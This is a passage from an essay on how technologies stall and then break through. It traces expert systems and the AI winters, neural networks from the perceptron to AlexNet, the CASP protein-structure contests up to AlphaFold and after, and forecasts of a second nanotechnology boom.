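2. If the battery is flat and more than five years old, replace it.

A mechanic types in that the engine does not turn, the headlights are dim and the battery is six years old. The program searches for a rule whose conditions are all on this list of facts. It finds one and adds "the battery is flat" to the list. It then searches again, finds that a second rule now applies, and recommends a new battery. Other systems start from a possible diagnosis and prompt the user for the facts that would support it. Either way, the mechanic can see which rules led to the answer.

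The program fails in cases its rules don't cover. If the headlights are dim because they are covered in mud, it still recommends a new battery. Engineers can add a rule about mud, but each new rule may conflict with the old ones. A system with 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs of rules to check, and one with 10,000 rules has nearly 50 million. XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment used to configure customers' orders, passed 10,000 rules by the end of the decade. It saved the company a lot of money but needed constant revision.

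Uncertainty caused a subtler problem. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, gave each rule a confidence between 0 and 1. If two rules supported a diagnosis with confidences of 0.6 and 0.5, it combined them as

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

This makes sense if the rules rest on separate evidence. If both depend on the same symptom, the program counts that symptom twice and overstates the certainty of its conclusion. Judea Pearl later addressed this with probability networks that record which pieces of evidence depend on one another. His book on the method appeared in 1988, when the boom was already failing.

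By then governments were investing alongside companies. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers with many processors applying logical rules in parallel. Its planners hoped for machines that could converse, translate and interpret pictures, and set a target of 100 million to a billion logical steps a second. By common estimates the project cost about $400 million. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade and included an attempt to build self-driving military vehicles. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the result as a government-funded bubble.

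Japanese engineers did build working parallel machines, but few people wanted them. Ordinary computers were improving so fast that specialized ones soon lost their advantage. Performing logical steps faster also did little to help a system that lacked the right rules. Measuring speed missed this problem, so the engineers could report gains every year without getting any closer to a machine that could converse. When the project ended in 1992, the ministry offered its software to anyone for free.

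At least one insider, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, gave a warning in time. At a conference panel in 1984, he described his "deep unease" about excessive expectations. His worst case was that within five years Strategic Computing would collapse, Japan would abandon the Fifth Generation, start-ups would fail and researchers would rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. Slides by Haigh, in *Artificial Intelligence*, state that all of this had happened by 1989. This is broadly right, although the Japanese project ran for three more years. In July 1990 the Wall Street Journal reported "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks" in the American AI industry, according to *Comments on Martin Lam's article*.

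McDermott gave a date but no probability, and his worst case was mostly about money and reputation. Another of Haigh's columns, *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and reached its lowest point around 1999. This second AI winter was a real bust but not a general stagnation, because speech and handwriting recognition improved greatly while attendance was falling. Expert systems also survived, as companies in the 1990s sold much the same technique under other names, such as "business logic".

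### What a perceptron cannot compute

Neural networks are older than expert systems. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, with money from the US military, built the Mark I Perceptron, which had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight output units. Each unit multiplied its inputs by their weights, added the products, and gave a 1 if the sum exceeded a threshold and a 0 otherwise. Training adjusted the weights until the machine's outputs matched those in a set of examples.

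Some very simple tasks defeat such a machine. "Exclusive or" should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is θ, the four possible cases require:

| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

If w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ, their sum is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ. But the last row requires that w₁ + w₂ not be greater than θ, so no choice of weights works, however long the training lasts.

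In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results about machines with one layer of trainable weights. Such a machine may first pass its inputs through fixed detectors that each look at part of the image. It can tell whether the number of black pixels is odd or even only if at least one detector looks at every pixel. It can tell whether a figure is in one piece only if the detectors look at more and more pixels as the image grows, without limit. A machine built from small local detectors can therefore do neither job on large images.

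None of this applies to networks with more layers. A network can compute exclusive or with one extra unit between the inputs and the output. That unit gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output unit adds the two inputs, subtracts twice the extra unit's value, and gives 1 if the result is above 0.5. For inputs 1 and 0 the result is 1, so the output is 1, and for inputs 1 and 1 it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output is 0.

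Many readers nevertheless concluded that neural networks in general were a dead end. Olazaran, a sociologist who studied the dispute, calls this the "official interpretation" and attributes it to the rise of symbolic AI, whose supporters came to control money and authority in the field. Minsky and Papert had encouraged this view by writing that they expected the extension to more layers to be "sterile", though they presented this as a judgment, not a theorem. Papert later complained, in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, that the standard history had cast him in a "romantic story" that resembled a fairy tale.

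The main obstacle was training networks with several layers. When such a network gives a wrong answer, the output does not show which of the earlier weights caused the error, and in 1969 nobody in the field had a practical way to find out. Minsky and Papert were right about the machines of the time and about a serious difficulty with larger ones, but they had no proof that the difficulty would last.

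### Back-propagation and the lean years

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized a solution, back-propagation, in *Nature* in 1986. It replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight produces a small change in the error. It then uses calculus to work backwards from the output and find how much each weight contributed to the error.

The smallest useful example has one input x, one middle unit h and one output y. The middle unit applies an S-shaped curve to w × x, and the output is y = v × h. If the correct answer is t, the error is E = ½(y − t)². The slopes of the error with respect to the two weights are

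∂E/∂v = (y − t) × h

∂E/∂w = (y − t) × v × h(1 − h) × x

The second formula reuses the output error (y − t) and passes it back through the weight v. Suppose x = 1, w = 0, v = 2 and the correct answer is 0. The curve gives h = 0.5, so y = 1 and E = 0.5. Both slopes equal 0.5. Moving each weight by a tenth of its slope in the direction that reduces the error gives v = 1.95 and w = −0.05. The output falls to about 0.95 and the error to about 0.45. Training repeats this step many times over many examples.

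Each layer reuses the calculations of the layer after it, so one backward pass finds the slopes for all the weights with about as much computation as running the network a few times. Testing the weights one by one would take a separate run for each, or a million runs for a network with a million weights.

Paul Werbos had already described a version of the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis, five years after *Perceptrons*, but few people noticed. A reader of the thesis would have known that the main argument against larger networks was failing, at a time when publications and funding did not reflect this. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a controversy that researchers closed in the late 1960s and reopened two decades later. The 1986 *Nature* paper appeared the year attendance at AI conferences peaked, so the field's popularity began to fall just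 as one of its most important methods became widely known.

Interest in neural networks rose for a while and then faded again. In 1994 David Brée, who led the AI group at Manchester University, said that AI was mostly "thrashing around" with perhaps three "islands of success", of which neural networks were the most recent. The main AI textbook of 1995 had one chapter on them out of 27. Haigh, drawing on the journalist Cade Metz, writes that they remained marginal until the 2010s.

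In the 2000s the researchers most committed to neural networks worked mainly outside the traditional American centres. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began a programme on Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, directed by Hinton. It brought together a few dozen people, including Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York, and helped pay for their meetings. Hinton's group popularized the name "deep learning" for networks with many layers. Since 2022 some critics have said that this approach has stopped improving.

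Neural networks also had low standing in computer vision. In early 2012 LeCun withdrew a paper from the field's leading conference and complained in an open letter about years of poor reviews for systems that learn their own visual features. The distrust was mutual. When the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee in 2011, few were interested. By then their own conference, on Neural Information Processing Systems, was growing much larger than the main American AI meeting, so observers who judged neural networks by their place within "AI" were following the wrong conferences.

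### The image contest of 2012

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 its organizers held a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, from breeds of dog to kinds of vehicle. A program made five guesses for each photograph, and the organizers counted an error if all five were wrong. They did not release the correct answers for the test photographs.

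Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered the 2012 image contest with a network later known as AlexNet. It had about 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million photographs.

| Entry | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Winner, 2010 | 28.2% |
| Winner, 2011 | 25.8% |
| Runner-up, 2012 | 26.2% |
| Winner, 2012 (AlexNet) | 15.3% |

The winning error rate fell by about 9% from 2010 to 2011 and by 41% the next year. These comparisons are approximate because the organizers changed some of the categories between contests. AlexNet's best score depended partly on extra training photographs, but without them its error rate was 16.4%, still almost ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

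The runner-up in 2012 did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. Most of the competing programs used visual features that engineers had designed by hand, and these methods seem to have stopped improving. Someone who said that summer that image recognition had stalled would have misjudged the field, even though the description fit nearly every team in the contest. Olazaran argued in 1991 that evidence alone cannot settle a scientific dispute, because each side can always reinterpret it. The contest's shared test and hidden answers made such reinterpretation much harder. Within a few years, nearly all the leading entrants used deep networks.

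### What an observer could have seen beforehand

Cheque-reading machines were the earliest commercial sign of progress. In the mid-1980s, researchers at Bell Labs began training neural networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service. NCR built the technology into machines that read cheques in 1996. Lighthill had thought this task out of reach, and banks probably wouldn't have paid for a system that misread cheques too often. But reading ten digits is a narrow problem, and anyone who took the machines as a sign of an imminent breakout would have been sixteen years early.

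Early successes in speech recognition did not depend on neural networks, but a careful observer could have concluded from them that learning from large amounts of data was beating expert knowledge, the reverse of what the builders of expert systems had assumed. Researchers had long thought that a machine would have to understand language to transcribe it. In the 1970s a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek instead used statistics to estimate which word was likely to follow another. The group trained its system on a huge collection of text, including 100 million words of legal documents from the company's antitrust case. By about 1992 such methods had displaced handwritten rules in most research on language.

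Neural networks reached speech recognition later. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students spent a few months on a project at Microsoft and matched a system the company had been developing for more than a decade. Another of his students took the method to Google, which soon used it on Android phones. These results were probably the best warning available, because they came up to three years before the image contest, from the same small group, and on a problem where large companies had strong reasons to measure errors carefully.

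Networks were also winning contests. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano won competitions in handwriting recognition in 2009. In 2011 it won a contest to recognize German traffic signs, using networks trained on graphics processors, the chips that draw video game images. In the final results its network misread 0.54% of the signs, compared with an average of 1.16% for people who took the same test. A network had thus beaten people at a visual task a year before AlexNet, although traffic signs are far more uniform than the photographs in ImageNet.

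These signs are easy to pick out in retrospect, and other approaches also produced exciting results. In a 1996 survey the philosopher Andy Clark listed three main approaches to AI: symbolic programs, neural networks and "artificial life", a broad group that included simulated evolution and insect-like robots. Artificial life attracted great interest in the early 1990s and then, as Haigh puts it, "fizzled as a meta discipline". Enthusiastic followers and a few impressive demonstrations therefore did not reliably predict success. Neural networks differed because by 2011 they were beating established methods on several unrelated tasks, in tests set by people other than their developers.

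Everyone could see that the cost of computing was falling, and this affected all of these results. In 1984 IBM's speech system needed a mainframe working overnight to process one sentence. By the end of the 1990s a home computer could keep up with a speaker. If "overnight" means eight hours and a sentence takes three seconds to say, processing became nearly 10,000 times as fast in about fifteen years, doubling in speed roughly every fourteen months. Better programs account for part of that gain. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the cheap computers that displaced expert systems also gave neural-network researchers the power they needed.

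AlexNet took five or six days to train on two graphics cards made for video games. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months, it grows about 1,600-fold in sixteen years. At that rate, the same training on the same budget would have taken about 25 years in 1996, when banks were starting to use the cheque readers. An observer who knew how large a network had to be could have used that trend to predict roughly when researchers could afford one. But nobody knew the necessary size, and the labelled collection of photographs needed for training did not exist until 2009.

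## Protein structure prediction, 1994 to 2020

Biologists who predict protein structures had a shared collection of examples and a regular contest long before image recognition researchers did. Experimenters had been depositing the structures they solved in the public Protein Data Bank since 1971, and a contest to predict structures hidden from the entrants began in 1994. The contest's scores show a stall, an early sign that the stall was ending, and then a breakout.

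### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty kinds. Most chains fold into one shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the amino acid sequence cheaply from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. They have therefore long wanted to compute the shape from the sequence.

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest held every two years. Its organisers, led by the biologist John Moult, collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have solved, or are about to solve, but have not yet published. Teams receive the sequences and usually have three weeks to send back models. Independent assessors, who don't know which team made which model, then compare the models with the experimental structures. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult,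 Fidelis and colleagues, 2007), a report on the 2006 contest, says CASP was started partly because misleading claims of success were getting into print far more often than in most other disciplines. A count of publications would therefore have been a poor guide to progress.

The main score, GDT_TS, follows one carbon atom in each amino acid. The assessors lay the model over the real structure and count what percentage of these atoms lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages. In an invented protein of 100 amino acids, suppose a model puts 20 atoms within 1 ångström, 40 within 2, 65 within 4 and 83 within 8. Its score is

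(20 + 40 + 65 + 83) / 4 = 52

A random model typically scores between 20 and 30, according to the organisers' report on the 2018 contest (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). A model that scores above about 50 usually has the right overall shape, so the invented model just passes. Above about 75, many of the fine details are right too. The practical ceiling is around 90 because experimental structures also contain errors.

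Teams do much better when they can use the known shape of a related protein as a template. The hardest targets have no detectable relative of known shape, and they are the best test of whether anyone can predict structure from sequence. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that CASP's targets are also usually harder than a newly solved structure picked at random.

### Years of little progress

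The first rows of this table are in words because the organisers plotted trends for the early contests and seldom quoted a single best score. The last column covers contact prediction, which becomes important later.

| Contest | Best models of the hardest targets | Precision of the best contact predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Nearly random | Not tested |
| 2000 | New methods caused excitement, mostly on small proteins | About 20% |
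| 2006 | Some impressive small models, no detectable overall advance | About 20% |
| 2008–2012 | Very limited improvement; scores above 50 almost unknown for proteins over 100 amino acids | About 20% |
| 2014 | Accurate models of two larger proteins | 27% |
| 2016 | Half of 32 targets over 100 amino acids scored above 50 | 47% |
| 2018 | Trend above 60 | 70% |
| 2020 | Trend about 85 | Almost unchanged |

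Researchers in the field noticed the stall. After the 2000 CASP contest, Murzin (*Progress in protein structure prediction*, 2001) agreed that CASP had transformed the field but asked, "has there been progress over the years?" In 2007 Moult and colleagues wrote that the new template-free methods "seem to have run out of steam for the moment", though they warned that there were too few template-free targets to reveal small gains. After the 2014 contest, the organisers described template-free modelling as having been largely stuck for a decade.

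These experts were right that work on the hardest targets had stalled, but none of them called the problem insoluble, predicted that the stall would last, or said when it would end. The stall also affected only part of the field. The quality of typical models built from templates roughly doubled between 1994 and 2006, and the number of participating groups grew from 35 to 253. Protein structure prediction is therefore a poor example of experts dismissing a technology just before it worked.

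The organisers were less successful at guessing what would end the stall. In 2007 they thought it "clear that to advance further, more physics must be brought back into modeling". The following year they added a category for refining rough models, because they assumed that only detailed simulation of the forces between atoms could make a model fully accurate. After 2020 they wrote that this assumption seemed to have been wrong.

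Moult and colleagues reported "little sign of progress" in contact prediction but kept it in the contest because some participants were convinced that it would matter in the long run. Contact prediction did eventually restart progress in structure prediction, but in 2006 those participants had no results to support their conviction.

### Working out which parts touch

A contact predictor predicts which amino acids lie close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. If two positions change together across many aligned sequences of related proteins, they may touch. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 20 sits against a negatively charged one at position 75. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 20 makes the two repel each other, and the protein may stop working unless position 75 changes as well. Versions of the protein in different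 species therefore tend to have both changes or neither.

Researchers proposed this in 1994, but chains of contacts misled them. If position 20 touches 75, and 75 touches 140, then 20 and 140 will also tend to change together, even if they are far apart. Suppose, to simplify, that the correlation is 0.8 for each touching pair. The correlation between 20 and 140 will then be about 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which may be higher than for some pairs that really do touch. The remedy is to calculate how strongly two positions are still linked when the third is held fixed. For 20 and 140 this is

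(0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0

For positions 20 and 75, with position 140 held fixed, the same formula gives about 0.62. The correction removes the false contact and keeps the real one. From about 2011, several groups published methods that made this kind of correction for all pairs of positions at once. The methods needed at least several hundred related sequences for each protein, and genome sequencing was supplying more of them.

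Contact prediction did not improve significantly from 2000 to 2014, despite huge quantities of new sequences, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' report on the 2020 contest. An observer who expected progress because the databases were growing would have been wrong for more than a decade.

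The CASP contest scores contact predictions by precision, the share that are correct. For a protein of 200 amino acids, the assessors check a team's 40 most confident predictions for pairs of positions at least 24 places apart. The best precision was still around 20% in 2012, or about 8 of the 40, according to *Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12*, and it reached 27% in 2014, or about 11. Also in 2014, *Improving Contact Prediction along Three Dimensions* described an accuracy "previously believed to be unattainable". Someone who read the journals could have known about the new methods about three years before they improved the contest results.

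In 2014 David Baker's group at the University of Washington used contacts, pairs of amino acids linked by evolutionary data, to predict the structure of a 256-amino-acid target that resembled no available template. *Large-scale determination of previously unsolved protein structures using evolutionary information* describes how the group's program started with a stretched-out chain and made many random changes to find shapes with lower energy. The program also pulled the linked pairs together, starting with pairs close along the chain and then adding more distant ones. But that year's contest had 45 protein parts without templates, and the new approach produced accurate models of only two relatively large proteins, which an observer could reasonably have put down to luck.

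The 2016 results showed much clearer progress, although DeepMind, the AI company that later won the contest, had not yet entered. Most groups had adopted the new methods, and the best precision rose to 47%, or about 19 of the 40. Half of the 32 longer targets without templates scored above 50, which such proteins had almost never done before. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2018), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, called this the clearest case in the contest's history of a theoretical advance improving models.

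Researchers recognised the progress at different speeds. *Modularity of Protein Folds as a Tool for Template-Free Modeling of Structures*, whose tests used proteins released in late 2015, still called template-free modelling "a work in progress" that needed new methods before it could produce useful models. The organisers also changed their view of the 2016 results. In 2018 they wrote that the hardest models had improved "dramatically", but in 2021, after seeing the 2020 results, they wrote that contact precision in 2016 had been too low to have much effect on structures. People who judge a past sign of progress after the breakout may therefore underrate how informative it was at the time.

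### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent, entered AlphaFold in the 2018 CASP prediction contest. Like several other teams, DeepMind used deep neural networks of the kind that had transformed image recognition after 2012. A protein's contacts can be drawn as a square grid, with a mark wherever two amino acids touch, and a network can learn to produce that grid much as it learns to process a picture. The networks trained on known structures and used evolutionary statistics from related proteins as part of their input.

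The whole field improved in 2018. The best contact precision reached 70%, or 28 of the 40 predicted contacts, and several groups came close. The 2016 winner would have finished below the top third, according to *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13*. DeepMind did especially well by predicting the distance between each pair of amino acids (19,900 pairs in a protein of 200), which carries more information than whether they touch. Its system, AlphaFold, turned the predicted distances into a penalty for each pair and then adjusted the chain to reduce the total penalty.

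The trend in the best models' accuracy scores stayed above 60 even on the hardest targets, where it had always dropped steeply before. By another common measure, AlphaFold produced highly accurate models for 24 of 43 hard protein parts, and the next best group did so for 14. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the new methods had essentially solved the problem of predicting a single protein's overall shape, if enough related sequences were known.

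After the 2018 contest, a careful observer could have made a rough forecast. About half the longer hard targets had passed 50 in 2016, and the trend was a little above 60 in 2018. These figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that scores were rising by perhaps ten points per contest. At that rate, the trend would have been about 70 in 2020 and would have reached 85 in time for the 2024 contest. It reached 85 in 2020, so the forecast would have been four years late, but far better than expecting the earlier stall to continue.

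For 2020 DeepMind built an almost entirely different system, AlphaFold2. It trained on roughly 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank and took related sequences, and known relatives where there were any, as input. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, there were four main changes:

- The network produced the position of every atom directly, with no separate step to build a structure from distances.
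- It used attention, a technique for learning which parts of the input bear on which others, in place of the older methods for processing images.
- Its design included some facts about proteins, such as the geometry of chemical bonds.
- It estimated how far each part of its answer could be trusted.

AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4. About two-thirds of the 96 targets had a best score above 90, a level the organisers considered competitive with experiment. Other groups beat AlphaFold2 on only four targets. In the assessors' ranking, which adds up how far each group stands above the average, AlphaFold2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up 90.8. The best models scored at least 80 on three-quarters of the hardest targets.

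The best contact precision rose only from 74.4% in 2018 to 75.1% in 2020, according to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*. Teams had shifted their effort to predicting distances, so the measure that had been the earliest sign of the breakout levelled off just as the breakout happened.

The number of research groups in CASP did not foreshadow the breakout either. It was 96 in 2016, 98 in 2018 and 97 in 2020. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that the other participants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but that these were divided among many competing groups. They also credit the academic groups with the ideas behind DeepMind's 2018 system. *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* found that the second-best method of 2020 outperformed the best of 2018, so the rest of the field was still advancing quickly. The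 breakout had already begun, and without DeepMind it would probably have come more slowly.

### How experts reacted

The organisers called the 2020 results astonishing and declared the problem solved "at least for single, ordered, proteins". They added that it was probably the first serious scientific problem AI had solved. DeepMind caused controversy by at first releasing fewer details than CASP expects of its conference speakers, but it published the full method in 2021. By then Baker's group had reported similar accuracy with its own networks. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind.

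Some scientists objected to the word "solved" because AlphaFold2 used the sequences of related proteins, which a real protein does not need in order to fold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reply that AlphaFold2's accuracy on the hardest targets did not depend on how many related sequences were known. But DeepMind's larger tests found some loss of accuracy with fewer than about thirty sequences, although many of those models were still very good.

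A second objection was that AlphaFold2 predicts the final shape but does not show how the chain gets there. Part of this concern dates from a 1968 argument by the biologist Cyrus Levinthal. If each of 100 links in a chain could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. No protein could try them all, so Levinthal inferred that every protein must fold along a specific path. The organisers reject this inference because a chain's energy falls as it folds, which guides it towards the final shape. Lighthill's argument about combinatorial explosion had a similar flaw, because it also assumed that a solver must search nearly everything. But the organisers accept that nobody fully understands what the network has learned about the physics. Anyone who considers this the central problem can fairly say that it remains open.

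### What remained unsolved

Most proteins work with other molecules, and by 2020 predictions of protein complexes had improved only a little. They improved enormously at the next contest, in 2022, when groups adapted AlphaFold to the task. "Everyone is using AlphaFold," the computational biologist Yang Zhang said in Nature's *After AlphaFold*.

Progress slowed again at the 2024 contest. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, write that "things seem to have stalled". That description covers several situations. Scores for single proteins had levelled off because most models already matched the experimental structures about as closely as experimental error allows. Predictions of complexes probably still had room to improve, and models were poor for three of the eight complexes in which an antibody or similar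 molecule binds its target. For RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds, nearly all models were poor without a template, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Predictions were also poor for molecules that switch between several shapes.

Drug designers want to know where a small molecule attaches to a protein and how tightly. AlphaFold3, DeepMind's 2024 system, placed about half of the test molecules to within roughly one ångström, which the organisers consider a realistic standard for chemists. Every group predicted poorly how tightly the molecules would bind.

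The organisers still expect progress to resume, some of it by the next contest. They think a shortage of training data explains much of the trouble. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024. For proteins with small molecules attached, a project called OpenBind aims to produce 500,000 structures within five years. The organisers also see promise in combining physics with deep learning, which worked best in 2024 for RNA and antibodies. Physics may therefore help where data are scarce, even though it proved unnecessary for predicting single proteins.

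Newer AI systems still rely heavily on the public databases. In December 2026, Zheng tested general-purpose coding agents in *Dream-Folding-Bench* and found that they predicted structures reasonably well when they could consult sequence and structure databases, but much less accurately without them. The supply of predicted structures has also grown. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes a vast open atlas made with a system called ESMFold2.

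The 2026 contest was the first test of the organisers' optimism. 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best result. A ranking only compares teams with one another, and the report gives no accuracy figures to show whether the field as a whole had started improving again.

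## Nanotechnology and the forecast of a second boom

Protein researchers could see their field stall and recover because they had one problem and one repeated test. Nanotechnology has no single problem or test, because the word covers sunscreens, computer chips and hypothetical machines that would build objects atom by atom. People who wanted to know whether the field was advancing therefore mostly counted patents, papers and sales. In 2012 two German researchers, whose counts showed patents falling by 2009, forecast that the pause would be short, and enough time has now passed to check their forecast.

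### Small particles and molecular machines

The US government defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at sizes of about 1 to 100 nanometres, where materials can behave in unusual ways. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), the annual report on the American programme.

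Small pieces of a material behave differently from large ones partly because they have more surface for the same amount of material. A cube one centimetre across has a surface area of 6 square centimetres. Cut into cubes 10 nanometres across, the same material has a surface area of 600 square metres, more than two tennis courts. Many chemical reactions happen at surfaces, so a catalyst made of fine particles can be far more effective per gram. At the smallest sizes, quantum effects can also change a material's colour or how well it conducts electricity.

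Companies use these effects to improve products they already make. *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*, an article from about 2007 on the nanotechnology news site Nanowerk, calls this "evolutionary" nanotechnology. It contrasts this with a "revolutionary" kind, in which machines would build devices and even whole factories atom by atom.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler had popularised the idea of such machines in a 1986 book. Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a spherical form of carbon, argued that they could not work. He said a machine's fingers, being made of atoms, would be too thick to work around a single atom and would tend to stick to it. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes already assemble molecules without them. Smalley's objection, like Newcomb's argument from size, ruled out one design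 at most. But Drexler's supporters, unlike the Wrights, had no machine to show, and the public programmes that followed paid mostly for ordinary nanomaterials and devices.

### Budgets and trillion-dollar forecasts

Mihail Roco of the US National Science Foundation proposed a national nanotechnology programme at the White House in March 1999. The National Nanotechnology Initiative began in 2001 with $464 million, according to Plunkett Research, a market research firm. Federal agencies spent $2.25 billion on it in 2024. The White House requested $1.45 billion for 2026, about 32% less than the estimate for 2025. That request would bring the total since 2001 to nearly $47 billion. The European Union set aside about €3.5 billion for 2007 to 2013, but that also covered other new materials and production methods. The American total depends on what each agency classes as nanotechnology, and NASA's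 recent figures include work it had not previously reported.

Forecasters expected sales to grow much faster than budgets. A National Science Foundation workshop report estimated in 2000 that the world market would reach $1 trillion a year by 2015. In 2004 the consulting firm Lux Research forecast that revenue from products containing nanotechnology would rise from $13 billion that year to $292 billion in 2009 and $2.6 trillion in 2014, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. By 2008 Lux was forecasting $3.1 trillion for 2015.

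These figures are so large because they include the full price of any product that contains some nanotechnology. Nanowerk takes an example from Cientifica, another consulting firm, which forecast a market of $2.95 trillion by 2015. If a $100 dose of a drug contains ten cents' worth of nanomaterial, Cientifica counts the whole $100. Energy Daily reported that Lux's forecast of $2.6 trillion included only $13 billion, or 0.5%, for nanomaterials themselves. In August 2010, Nanowerk (2010) described a forecast of $26 billion for 2015 that counted only nanomaterials, tools and devices, which is less than a hundredth of Cientifica's figure.

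Some of the same forecasters also reported signs of trouble. Seven years into the American programme, Cientifica wrote that "there appears to be little sign of a nanotechnology based industry". According to Process Engineering's *Nano market to recover from failings* (2008), Lux noted that the number and value of nanotechnology deals had fallen for the first time in 2007, and concluded that the pioneering companies had struggled to find good business models.

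### Schmoch's double boom

In *Double-boom cycles and the comeback of science-push and market-pull*, Schmoch (2007) compared patents, publications and market figures over several decades. Of 44 complex technologies, 22 showed a double boom, in which patents rose to a first peak, declined and then rose again.

Schmoch proposed a cause for each phase:

- **First boom.** Scientists open up a new field, and they and companies patent what they find. Schmoch calls this science push.
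- **Decline.** Companies have spent heavily on research but sell too little to justify it, so they file fewer patents. Scientific publications stop growing even earlier.
- **Second boom.** Researchers remove a central obstacle, and companies file patents on specific uses that customers want. In industrial robots, the missing piece was complex computer control. Schmoch calls this phase market pull.

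Patenting in industrial robots and in immobilised enzymes, which are fixed to a solid support so that manufacturers can reuse them, first peaked about 15 years after the first visible activity. A second boom began about ten years after that peak. Market activity showed no matching cycle, so sales figures would not have revealed the turning points.

Half of the 44 technologies did not follow this pattern, and the chance that a declining field recovers depends on what those 22 did. If all of them grew without interruption, every field that declined also recovered. If 11 of them declined and never recovered, the recovery rate was 22 out of 33, or 67%. If all 22 did, it was 50%. The true rate for all technologies may be lower still, since a researcher choosing fields in the 2000s was less likely to include forgotten ones. Gartner's hype cycle, a consulting firm's model in which expectations peak,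 collapse and recover, also includes a recovery that many technologies never make.

The obstacle need not be scientific either, so an observer who waits for a laboratory breakthrough can miss it. Patents on fuel cells for cars also moved in a cycle, but a 2011 analysis by Bertram attributed the delay mainly to moderate oil prices, which left drivers little reason to switch.

### The forecast of 2012

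Schmoch and Thielmann (2012), in *Cyclical long-term Development of Complex Technologies*, applied the double-boom idea to nanotechnology. Hariolf Grupp, who designed the first general model of these cycles, had already used an earlier version of the idea successfully in this field. In 1993, when few people had heard of nanotechnology, he predicted that it would grow strongly.

The researchers counted patents in three ways, and the slump looked different in each. The narrow official class for nanotechnology covered only core techniques and had the fewest applications. A broader European code added specific uses, and its count had been falling since 2005. The broadest count came from a search with about 40 linked keyword queries, which also caught inventions that used nanotechnology as one of several elements. That count rose strongly until 2007, then more slowly, and slipped in 2009.

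Trends also differed by subfield and country. In the broadest count, chemistry, biotechnology and optics had declined for two years, while electronics was still growing. American applications had fallen since 2006 and Japanese ones since 2007, and German ones had stopped growing. Applications from all other countries combined were still rising quickly.

In the double-boom pattern, publications level off before patents do, but nanotechnology publications had grown by 9% a year since 2008, down from a peak of 22% in 2001–2002. Schmoch and Thielmann attributed this growth to public funding, which pays for work at universities whether or not companies can sell the results. Only physics papers had levelled off, which they thought might reflect a shift towards applied research.

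They forecast "an intermediate stagnation before a second steep growth" and expected the pause to be shorter and shallower than in other fields. They acknowledged serious obstacles: scientists did not fully understand many of the surface effects, manufacturers often could not make nanomaterials cheaply in bulk, and nobody had good data on the hazards. But they believed customer demand and rising public support would make up for much of this. They also warned governments not to respond to the fall in patents by cutting funding sharply.

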